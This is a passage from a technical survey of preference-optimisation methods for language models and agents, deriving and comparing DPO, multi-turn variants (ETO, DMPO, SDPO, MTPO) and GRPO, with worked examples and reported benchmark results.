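Let $\beta$ be 0.1. Partway through training, the preferred plan has a log-ratio of +2, so it is 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The rejected plan has a log-ratio of −1, so it is 0.37 times as likely. Then

$$m = 0.1\times(2-(-1)) = 0.3, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3}} = 0.574, \qquad -\log P = 0.554$$

At the start of training both log-ratios were zero, which gave a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693, so the model has made a little progress on this pair. The next update moves the weights in the direction

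$$\beta\,(1-P)\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}$$

This update pushes the probability of the preferred plan up and the other's down, as GRPO does with a group of two, but the size of the push depends on how well the model already separates the pair. Here the weight $\beta(1-P)$ is 0.043. It would be 0.057 if the model ranked the plans in the wrong order by the same margin, and 0.005 if it ranked them correctly by a margin of 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's output could degenerate.

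To reach a probability of 0.95, the two log-ratios must be 29.4 apart. A plan's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so long texts can reach large margins through small changes to each token. If both plans have 500 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the preferred plan 3% more likely and each token of the rejected plan 3% less likely. This effect of length becomes a problem when one attempt is much longer than the other.

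DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, although at −1 and −4 the preferred plan has become less likely than it was at the start. This happens in practice, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why it should be expected. The average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference model. The preferred responses are then typical of what the reference model writes, so their probability tends to fall during DPO. The lost probability goes to other responses, including some that no judge has seen.

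### Many steps, many normalising terms

The agent now has its search and map tools again and works over several turns, numbered $t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$. We write $s_t$ for everything the agent has read and written before turn $t$, and $a_t$ for its action, which is the reasoning and tool call it writes in that turn. The agent receives a single reward $r(\tau)$ at the end.

The best policy has the same form as before, except that it applies turn by turn:

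$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the final reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible, minus the penalties still to come. Each state has its own normalising term $Z(s)$. Two attempts at the Lisbon request start in the same state, but by the second turn one has read a list of hotels and the other has read how steep the streets are, so their normalising terms differ from then on. If one attempt takes six turns and the other eleven, they also have different numbers of terms. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the terms cannot cancel under the usual penalty.

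That conclusion is too strong. Write $V(s) = \beta\log Z(s)$, which is the value of a state: what the best policy can expect to earn from there, net of penalties. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

If the history and the action completely determine the environment's reply, the agent knows which state comes next, so $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is simply $V(s_{t+1})$. Turn 0 then contributes $V(s_1)-V(s_0)$, turn 1 contributes $V(s_2)-V(s_1)$, and so on. When the turns are added up, every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The last turn contributes $r(\tau)-V(s_{T-1})$, which leaves

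$$r(\tau) = V(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

$V(s_0)$ depends only on the request, so it cancels between two attempts just as $Z(x)$ did. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove this for attempts, possibly of different lengths, that start from the same state and run to the end in an environment with no randomness. Their proof treats each token as a step. Within a single response, the environment has no randomness because each token is added to the text and nothing else happens, but an agent's environment is less predictable.

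Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when replies are random. The right-hand side gains one more term:

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\right]\Big)$$

This term measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each new state turned out than the agent could have expected. It is zero for a Python interpreter that always gives the same output for the same code, but generally not when the replies come from a person, another language model or a live website.

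Suppose both Lisbon attempts begin by asking about the same hotel. One finds a room and reaches a state with value 1.0. The other finds the hotel full and reaches a state with value 0.2. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected value was 0.6, so $C$ is +0.4 for the first attempt and −0.4 for the second. The gap in reward therefore includes 0.8 due to luck. The log-ratios for that turn cancel because both attempts asked the same question, so training attributes the 0.8 to whatever each attempt did afterwards. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this equals 8 units of log-ratio.

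A deterministic simulator can still cause this problem. If a mug is always in the same cupboard but nothing in the history reveals which one, the result of opening a cupboard is uncertain to the agent.

Xiong and colleagues suggest correcting for luck by training a network to estimate $V$. That would bring back the critic that DPO was meant to eliminate, and they left it for future work. They avoided the problem in their experiments by using mathematics questions and a Python interpreter. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they collected 30 attempts per question and paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one.

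They compared a loss that used log-ratios only for the tokens the model wrote, as in the sum above, with ordinary DPO applied to the whole transcript, including the interpreter's output. Leaving out the interpreter's output gave better results for all four models, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on each of two tests. With Gemma 1.1, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 77.5% to 81.7% with the whole transcript and to 83.9% without the interpreter's output. Bad code sometimes produced long, strange error messages, and learning to predict them probably hurt the model's reasoning. Replacing the reference model with the latest model after each round made an even larger difference. Accuracy reached only 79.9% when they kept the original reference model throughout.

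### Comparing an agent's attempts with an expert's

ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation) uses the same sum over turns. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) derives it by treating the whole trajectory as one long response, with a normalising term that depends only on the instruction. This would be exact if the agent could choose the entire transcript. In a random environment, the ideal distribution over transcripts gives more weight to those in which the hotel has a room, but no policy can make a room more likely to be available. The derivation is therefore sound when the environment's replies are predictable and approximate otherwise.

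The agent first learns to imitate expert trajectories. It then attempts each training task once, and each attempt is paired with the expert's trajectory for the same task. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the preferred one, and ties are dropped. After a round of DPO, the agent attempts the tasks again to produce new pairs.

Song and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks included, for example, boiling lead when training had covered only boiling water. Average rewards out of 100 were:

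| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The advantage over rejection sampling suggests that failed attempts contain useful information, since rejection sampling discards them. The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence. Song and colleagues attribute PPO's low scores to instability, but later GRPO runs with smaller models succeeded on more than 80% of ALFWorld tasks, so the scores probably reflect this PPO setup more than a limit of online training.

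On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and declined from the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the next two left the agent performing worse than it did with imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute these declines to narrow data, since every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories.

ETO also depends on how good the model is to begin with. In a test without expert trajectories, the untrained model scored 17.9 on WebShop, and ETO with pairs made from the model's own attempts lowered this to 12.5. Rejection sampling instead raised the score to 48.4, and applying ETO afterward raised it to 51.2. When most attempts are bad, the model seems to learn little from comparing them and much more from copying the few that succeed.

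### Correcting for length

Shi and colleagues changed the penalty so that the normalising term no longer depends on the state. The standard penalty compares the two models' action probabilities in each state. Their method, DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimisation), instead compares how often the two models end up in each state and take each action there. This frequency is the occupancy measure:

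$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later visits count for less. Since $d^\pi$ is a single distribution over all combinations of state and action, it has a single normalising constant $Z$, and the reward for one step becomes

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta\log Z$$

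Every step now contributes the same unwanted $\beta\log Z$, but a longer attempt contributes it more often. To fix that, Shi and colleagues divide each attempt's discounted total by the sum of its discount weights, so that every attempt contains $\beta\log Z$ exactly once and it cancels. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both models and cancel too. What remains is a DPO loss with the margin

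$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t}\phi(t,T^+)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)} - \sum_{t}\phi(t,T^-)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}\right], \quad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the two attempts' lengths. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the turns of a five-turn attempt get weights of 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early turns count for more because each one affects the chance of reaching every later state. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights still fall, to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so DMPO never quite turns into ETO. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn counts.

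The derivation wrongly assumes that an agent can aim for any occupancy measure. Each state contains its whole history, so an agent can reach a late state only by passing through particular earlier ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in general no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in a changing multi-turn environment, and they describe DMPO as a good approximation.

DMPO was tested on the same three benchmarks as ETO. In one set of experiments, the rejected attempts were full of repeated actions and meaningless words. With Llama-2, DMPO raised the average reward on WebShop from 0.641 to 0.666 compared with plain DPO, but lowered it on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 0.474 to 0.433. Across two models and five test sets, DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025. Its advantage was clearest when the rejected attempts were long, since plain DPO got rapidly worse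 as their length increased and DMPO did not. If a rejected attempt repeats one useless action forty times, an unweighted sum includes all forty, and the model can probably widen the margin between preferred and rejected attempts just by learning not to repeat itself.

Shi and colleagues then removed the noisy attempts and compared DMPO with ETO:

| | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar |
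|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Only the gain on familiar ScienceWorld tasks is sizeable. With the same base model, Song and colleagues had reported ETO scores of 0.738 and 0.650 on the two ScienceWorld tests, which are better than DMPO's scores here. The two papers' imitation baselines also differ, by more than ten points on the familiar tasks. Details of the training setup seem to matter at least as much as the choice between these losses.

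In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to both the data and the mathematics of this approach. They train agents for social conversations, such as negotiating a price. A conversation that goes badly usually contains many harmless turns, and a loss over the whole conversation trains the agent against those too. If the better conversation starts from scratch, it may have gone better only because the other party was more accommodating.

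They argue that DMPO misapplies the Bradley–Terry model by discounting later turns twice, since the occupancy measure already contains $\gamma^t$ and DMPO multiplies each reward by $\gamma^t$ again. They also say that DMPO's only justification for dividing by length is that it removes $Z$.

The complaint about double discounting is debatable. For attempts of a fixed length, the average reward under the occupancy measure equals the average discounted reward divided by the sum of the discount weights. DMPO compares attempts on that quantity, so it is at least consistent with its own objective. The complaint about length is stronger. Dividing by length assumes that judges care about the average quality of a turn rather than the total, and nothing in DMPO's derivation supports that assumption.

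SDPO, or segment-level direct preference optimisation, avoids the division by comparing segments with the same number of turns. GPT-4o reads a poor conversation and identifies the turn where the agent went wrong. The agent continues the conversation from there five times, and the best continuation becomes the preferred one if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o then selects the segment of that continuation that made the difference, usually three turns, and SDPO pairs it with a segment of equal length from the original. Each side contributes $\beta\log Z$ the same number of times, so it cancels, and the loss uses a plain sum of log-ratios over the two segments.

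However, SDPO's derivation is also an approximation because it relies on the same occupancy measure. Substituting that measure into a three-turn segment should count the first turn three times, the second twice and the last once, but SDPO's loss counts each turn once. The exact result also doesn't depend on equal length. In a predictable environment, the extra terms cancel even when complete attempts differ in length, but cutting two conversations at the same length leaves out whatever each one gained or lost after the cut.

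Whatever the theory, SDPO did best in Ma and colleagues' experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,019 pairs and tested it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated social situations. GPT-4o scored how far the agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship fared, from −5 to 5:

| Method | Goal, talking to a copy of itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o | Relationship, copy | Relationship, GPT-4o |
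|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
| DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 3.39 | 3.03 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 3.37 | 2.98 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 3.69 | 3.16 |

ETO and DMPO scored almost the same, so DMPO's weights made no visible difference here. SDPO's lead over them is modest and comes from a single test run, but it appeared again with a second model, Mistral. GPT-4o helped build SDPO's training pairs and also graded the results, which may have favoured SDPO.

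An experiment with segment lengths is more informative. With three turns on each side, the agent's goal score was 8.40 when it talked to a copy of itself. With five preferred turns against three rejected ones, it was 8.07. When the rejected segment was longer, with three rejected turns against one preferred or five against three, training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the leftover $Z$. A simpler possibility is that such a loss contains more terms that lower probabilities than terms that raise them. When they used every turn after the mistake, so that both conversations ran to their natural end at different lengths, the agent scored 8.19. This fits the exact result, in which attempts can differ in length as long as they are complete.

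### Looking for a policy that no other policy beats

All these losses depend on the Bradley–Terry model and on some way of cancelling normalising terms. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) introduces MTPO (multi-turn preference optimisation), which needs neither. It uses no hidden scores and trains on judgements of complete conversations.

A rater who sees only one turn can mistake a useful step for an error. A seller's very high opening price can look like a mistake, as can a chatbot's request for more details before answering, but the price may be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale. This problem gets worse during training, because the rater judges a turn by assuming how the agent will continue, and the agent changes how it continues as it learns.

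Without hidden scores, there may be no best plan to aim for. Suppose judges prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60% to 40%. An agent that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. But an agent that writes each plan a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. MTPO looks for a policy of this kind:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

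This is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no alternative beats more than half the time. To find it, the agent plays against itself. In each iteration $i$ it holds two complete conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the chance that one beats the other. A critic uses these results to estimate $Q_i(s,a)$, the chance that a conversation will beat a fresh one from the same policy after action $a$ in state $s$, minus later penalties. The update is

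$$\pi_{i+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_i(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta Q_i(s,a)}$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. When the policy stops changing, it equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Q/\beta}$ up to a constant, which is the same form as DPO's solution with a chance of winning in place of a reward. Shani and colleagues prove that the updates converge to the equilibrium, including in random environments, if the policy can be adjusted separately in every state. A language model only approximates this. MTPO also gives up much of what makes DPO simple, because it needs fresh conversations, a trained preference model and a critic.

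Education Dialogue is a test in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that has its own way of learning. In one sample conversation, the student asks for a discussion, the teacher insists on lecturing, and the student gives up. There is no formula for scoring such a lesson, so Google's Gemini Ultra compared pairs of complete lessons, and its choices served as the training data.

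Teacher models trained on complete lessons did better than those trained on single turns. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, fitting a reward model to judgements of complete lessons produced better lessons than fitting one to judgements of single turns in 82% of comparisons. One single-turn baseline, tested with a smaller judge, continued the lesson to the end from each candidate turn before the judge chose between the two turns, but it still did worse than every method trained on complete lessons.

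MTPO also beat the reward model trained on complete lessons. A variant that mixes in some of the reference model's behaviour won 71% of comparisons when the teacher model had 770 million parameters and 86% with the larger teacher. Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the comparisons, so these results measure how well each method learned Gemini Ultra's preferences rather than how well the lessons taught. The models were also very small by current standards.

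In the second test, Car Dealer, a numeric reward does exist. The agent sells a car to a simulated customer, and its reward is the price. Shani and colleagues turned prices into comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, so that MTPO never saw a price:

| Source of feedback | Trained on rewards | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the sale price | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| From a model fitted to stored comparisons | 53.2 | 58.6 |

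The figures are average rewards over five runs, with margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3. When the agent could use the price itself, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better than MTPO, so replacing a good numeric reward with comparisons lowered the average reward slightly. When both methods learned from stored comparisons, MTPO did much better. Those comparisons were generated with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a failure of the Bradley–Terry assumption can't explain the difference. Shani and colleagues suggest that a model that judges two conversations side by side may generalise better to new conversations than one that scores each separately.

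## Does the difference lie in the loss or in where the data comes from?

Standard DPO and GRPO use different losses, the formulas that turn feedback into an update. They also use different data, since DPO learns from attempts collected before training, while GRPO learns from fresh attempts that the model generates during training. To find out which difference matters more, researchers can write the two updates in the same form and see what still differs, or train DPO on fresh attempts and see whether it performs as well as GRPO. Both approaches suggest that fresh attempts matter more than the loss, at least when the task is to write a single response.

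### Successes minus failures

Suppose again that a script gives 1 to each plan that passes and 0 to each that fails, and that $k$ of the $G$ plans pass. Write $s_i$ for the direction that makes attempt $i$ more likely, and $b$ for the baseline. Before any division by the standard deviation, and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-b)\,s_i = \frac{1}{G}\Big[k(1-b)\,\bar{s}_+ - (G-k)\,b\,\bar{s}_-\Big]$$

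where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions for passes and failures. GRPO's baseline is the group average, so $b = k/G$. Both coefficients in the brackets then equal $k(G-k)/G$, which leaves

$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Dividing by $\sigma$, as GRPO does, gives the formula that Bay and Yearick proved. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same algebra that GRPO is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a model to favor good examples over bad ones.

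The passes and failures get equal total weight only because the baseline is the group's average score. With two passes in eight Lisbon plans, each side gets a weight of 0.19. If a critic had overestimated the model and predicted a score of 0.5, the passes would get 0.13 and the failures 0.38, and the update would mostly make the sampled plans less likely.

Like GRPO's update, DPO's raises the probability of a good attempt relative to a bad one. The two differ mainly in the coefficient that scales the update. GRPO's depends on how many attempts in the group passed, while DPO's is $\beta(1-P)$, which shrinks as the model learns to tell the two attempts apart.

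Something similar holds for scores of any kind. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's update, without the division by the standard deviation and with the other attempts' average as the baseline, is an average over all pairs in the group:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$$

GRPO already learns from comparisons, but it weights them by the difference in score, which ordinary preference pairs don't record. Eight plans, for example, make 28 pairs. If two plans pass and six fail, 12 pairs contain one of each, and the other 16 contribute nothing because their scores are equal. If a judge scores three plans 90, 80 and 60, the three pairs count in proportion to the gaps of 10, 20 and 30.

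The two papers disagree about why subtracting the group average works. Zhou and colleagues give the usual explanation, that the average estimates the reward the model normally gets on the request. They show that the error in GRPO's update equals the error of an ideal method that uses the true average, plus a term that shrinks with the square of the group size. They consider this term negligible at DeepSeekMath's group size of 64.

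Wu and colleagues think the accuracy of the estimate hardly matters. Two attempts at the same request by the same model have much in common, so much of the noise in their directions is shared and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference is less noisy than the successful attempt's direction alone only if the two directions are correlated enough, which means a correlation above one half when they are equally noisy. Wu and colleagues argue that the correlation should be substantial, but they don't measure it.

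### Training with two attempts

If an accurate average is unnecessary, a group of two should be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They trained each model for ten passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems, using groups of either two or sixteen attempts. Each batch contained 512 attempts, which covered 256 problems with groups of two and 32 with groups of sixteen. Because groups of two led to fewer updates, they used a learning rate eight times as high for those runs.

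Groups of two used 12.5% of the attempts and on average 21% of the training time, and Wu and colleagues report that they kept 98.1% of the performance. Averaging the accuracy on the five mathematics tests gives:

| Model and training problems | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, 2 vs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 vs 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 vs 9.3 |
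| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 vs 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO problems | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 vs 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO problems | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 vs 17.7 |

The 98.1% is slightly inflated because it includes what the models could already do before training. Groups of two kept about 94% of the improvement from training on average, and about 85% for the DeepSeek model, which started out strongest. The small models did worse with groups of two in all 15 comparisons on individual tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model did worse in only four of ten. Its accuracy fell short most on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, where it scored 64.8% instead of 69.7%. The DeepSeek model also solved fewer AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 tries, 46.8% instead of 56.4%.

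Even so, the result is hard to explain if GRPO depends on a good estimate of the average score, since the average of two right-or-wrong scores can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Part of the explanation is that the estimate improves over many groups. A passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 if its partner fails and 0 if its partner also passes. If the model passes with probability $p$, a pass therefore gets $1-p$ on average, and a failure likewise gets $-p$. A perfect baseline would give these same advantages if they weren't divided by the standard deviation. Groups of two therefore behave on average like Dr. GRPO, so the experiment changes the weighting of easy and hard problems as well as the group size.

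The weakness of small groups is that their samples more often all pass or all fail. For a model that passes 25% of the time, this happens in 62.5% of groups of two, compared with about 10% of groups of eight. Wu and colleagues added a version that draws new samples to replace pairs with matching results, and in a longer run it overtook groups of sixteen in less time. They also report that groups of two worked for geometry problems with diagrams and for writing code. All of these tasks have right-or-wrong rewards, and they leave graded scores for future work.

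There is no group size that is best for everything. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, calculate the best size for a fixed total number of attempts $N$. The expected squared error of an update is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right], \qquad G^* = 1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much what the model learns varies from one request to another, so a large $c_1$ favors covering more requests. The constant $c_3$ is large when scores vary a lot within a request, which favors making more attempts at each one. The best group size doesn't depend on $c_2$. It is two if $c_1$ and $c_3$ are equal, and eight if $c_3$ is 49 times as large as $c_1$.

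Zhou and colleagues had said that the best size depends on the training data and the model but not on the budget or the length of training. Gong and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, found that it also changes during training. They re-estimated it from a small pilot sample about every 50 updates, which gave better results than fixed sizes on mathematics and code but modestly increased training time.

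Experiments on other tasks disagree about group size, as one would expect if the best size depends on the task:

- In *Search-E1* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent, cutting the group from five to three cost 0.9 points, while raising it to eight added 0.1 points for 46% more compute. Some of the loss with three came from another part of the method, which needed successful attempts to learn from.
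- In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), larger groups generally made a model worse at Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 0.78 with large groups and 0.85 with small ones.
- *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite. On one moderation task the score was 0.17 with eight attempts per prompt and 0.65 with 64, before falling to 0.55 with 128. On another task it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64 over the same range.

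The moderation result is some evidence about open-ended work, because part of the reward for moderation came from a model applying a written list of criteria. Two attempts were nearly enough for algebra, but it would be risky to assume they are enough for the Lisbon agent.

### Similar updates, different destinations

Two methods can push a model in similar directions and still stop in different places. Vojnovic and Yun worked out where GRPO with its original KL penalty stops, ignoring clipping and assuming that the model can represent any policy. Let $\bar{A}(y)$ be the average advantage of response $y$ when the rest of its group comes from the final policy. Every response that the policy still writes satisfies

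$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{1-\bar{A}(y)/\beta}$$

Standard preference training multiplies the reference probability of a response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the result. For any group size, GRPO instead divides the reference probability by a quantity that falls as the response's advantage rises.

Because groups of two register only which score is higher, the final policy doesn't depend on the size of the gap either. Suppose the agent can write only two Lisbon plans and the reference model writes the better one 10% of the time. The judge always gives the better plan 0.80 and the other 0.70, and $\beta$ is 0.04, as in the original GRPO. The final policies write the better plan this often:

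| Method | Scores of 0.80 and 0.70 | Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training on these scores | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Under standard training, a small difference in quality doesn't justify a large departure from the reference model. GRPO ignores the size of the difference and keeps making the better plan more likely until the model rarely produces a worse one to compare it with. A developer may want this when the scores come from a reliable checker, but it is more worrying when a judge gives one plan 0.71 and another 0.70 because of a quirk in how it scores.

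Vojnovic and Yun show that two changes together restore the standard policy: using a penalty with the gradient of the usual KL divergence, and no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Changing only the penalty gives the reference probability multiplied by $e^{\bar{A}(y)/\beta}$. For groups of two, this is close to the equilibrium that MTPO is designed to find. In systems that drop the penalty, only early stopping keeps the model near the reference.

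DPO avoids this only if its labels are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If a program labels pairs by always choosing the plan with the higher score, it discards the size of the difference in score, as GRPO does with groups of two. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the better plan's share approaches 100%, so how far the model moves depends mostly on the learning rate and when training stops.

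### DPO with fresh attempts

In theory, data can matter more than the choice of loss. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) compares online DPO with fitting a reward model and then computing the best policy for it. If both methods use the same history of comparisons and solve their optimization problems exactly, they produce the same policy after every round. Real training only approximates those solutions, so the equivalence needed to be tested by experiment.

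In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared DPO and GRPO using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy of the model generates responses while another trains on them, and the generating copy receives the new weights every $s$ updates. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and semi-online at larger values. In the offline runs, the generating copy never receives new weights. They ran DPO across this range but GRPO only at $s=1$.

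For mathematics, a checker compared each answer with the known one. GRPO used the results as scores for groups of eight. DPO paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped problems where all the answers agreed. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
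| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO, yet it closes the entire 4.4-point gap between offline DPO and GRPO on Math500. This suggests that the gap comes from the data rather than the loss. Refreshing the model's attempts every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update.

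The second task was closer to the problem of missing rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 opening messages from real conversations with ChatGPT, for which no correct answers exist, and scored responses with Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on preferences. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, then had GPT-4 models compare the trained model's responses with a baseline's:

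| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

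(The paper prints these columns under the wrong headings. The order here follows the types of error margin and a later table that repeats some of the results.)

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on six of the seven measures across both tasks, and about a quarter on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. The shortfall can't be due to training on responses from a different source, because the offline responses came from the same starting model. Those responses stayed fixed while the model changed during training.

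The two online methods were within a point of each other on mathematics. On open-ended instructions, online DPO led by 4 to 8 points on three measures and trailed by 4 on the fourth. "Similar" is fair for the mathematics results but slightly overstates how close the rest are, and which method scores higher depends on the benchmark and the judge.

Lanchantin and colleagues also changed the loss while keeping the source of the attempts the same. In one test on mathematics, they applied DPO to every pairing of a correct answer with an incorrect one, so that it used the whole group, as GRPO does. In another, they added GRPO's loss to DPO's. Neither change made a substantial difference.

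The training details did matter. Online DPO on mathematics was stable only when the reference model was refreshed too. When it stayed fixed, responses could shrink to almost nothing, probably because the model's short answers were more often correct at the start and training pushed it too far towards them. Xiong and colleagues' mathematics agents also did better with a refreshed reference model. On the open-ended task, responses tended to grow longer instead, because the reward model favoured length. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the version of the model with the highest length-adjusted reward.

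What the reward measured also mattered more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. Training with online DPO on the open-ended messages alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both tasks together gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. The models that specialised in each task scored 58.7% and 62.8, respectively.

These results are limited to one 8-billion-parameter starting model. The margins of error, typically 1 to 2 points on Math500 and AlpacaEval, come from evaluating finished models rather than from repeating the training. The experiments used a version of GRPO without either of the divisions that Dr. GRPO removes. Lanchantin and colleagues trained with DPO on old attempts but didn't try this with GRPO, so the study doesn't show how GRPO responds to stale data.

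### Online DPO still needs a judge

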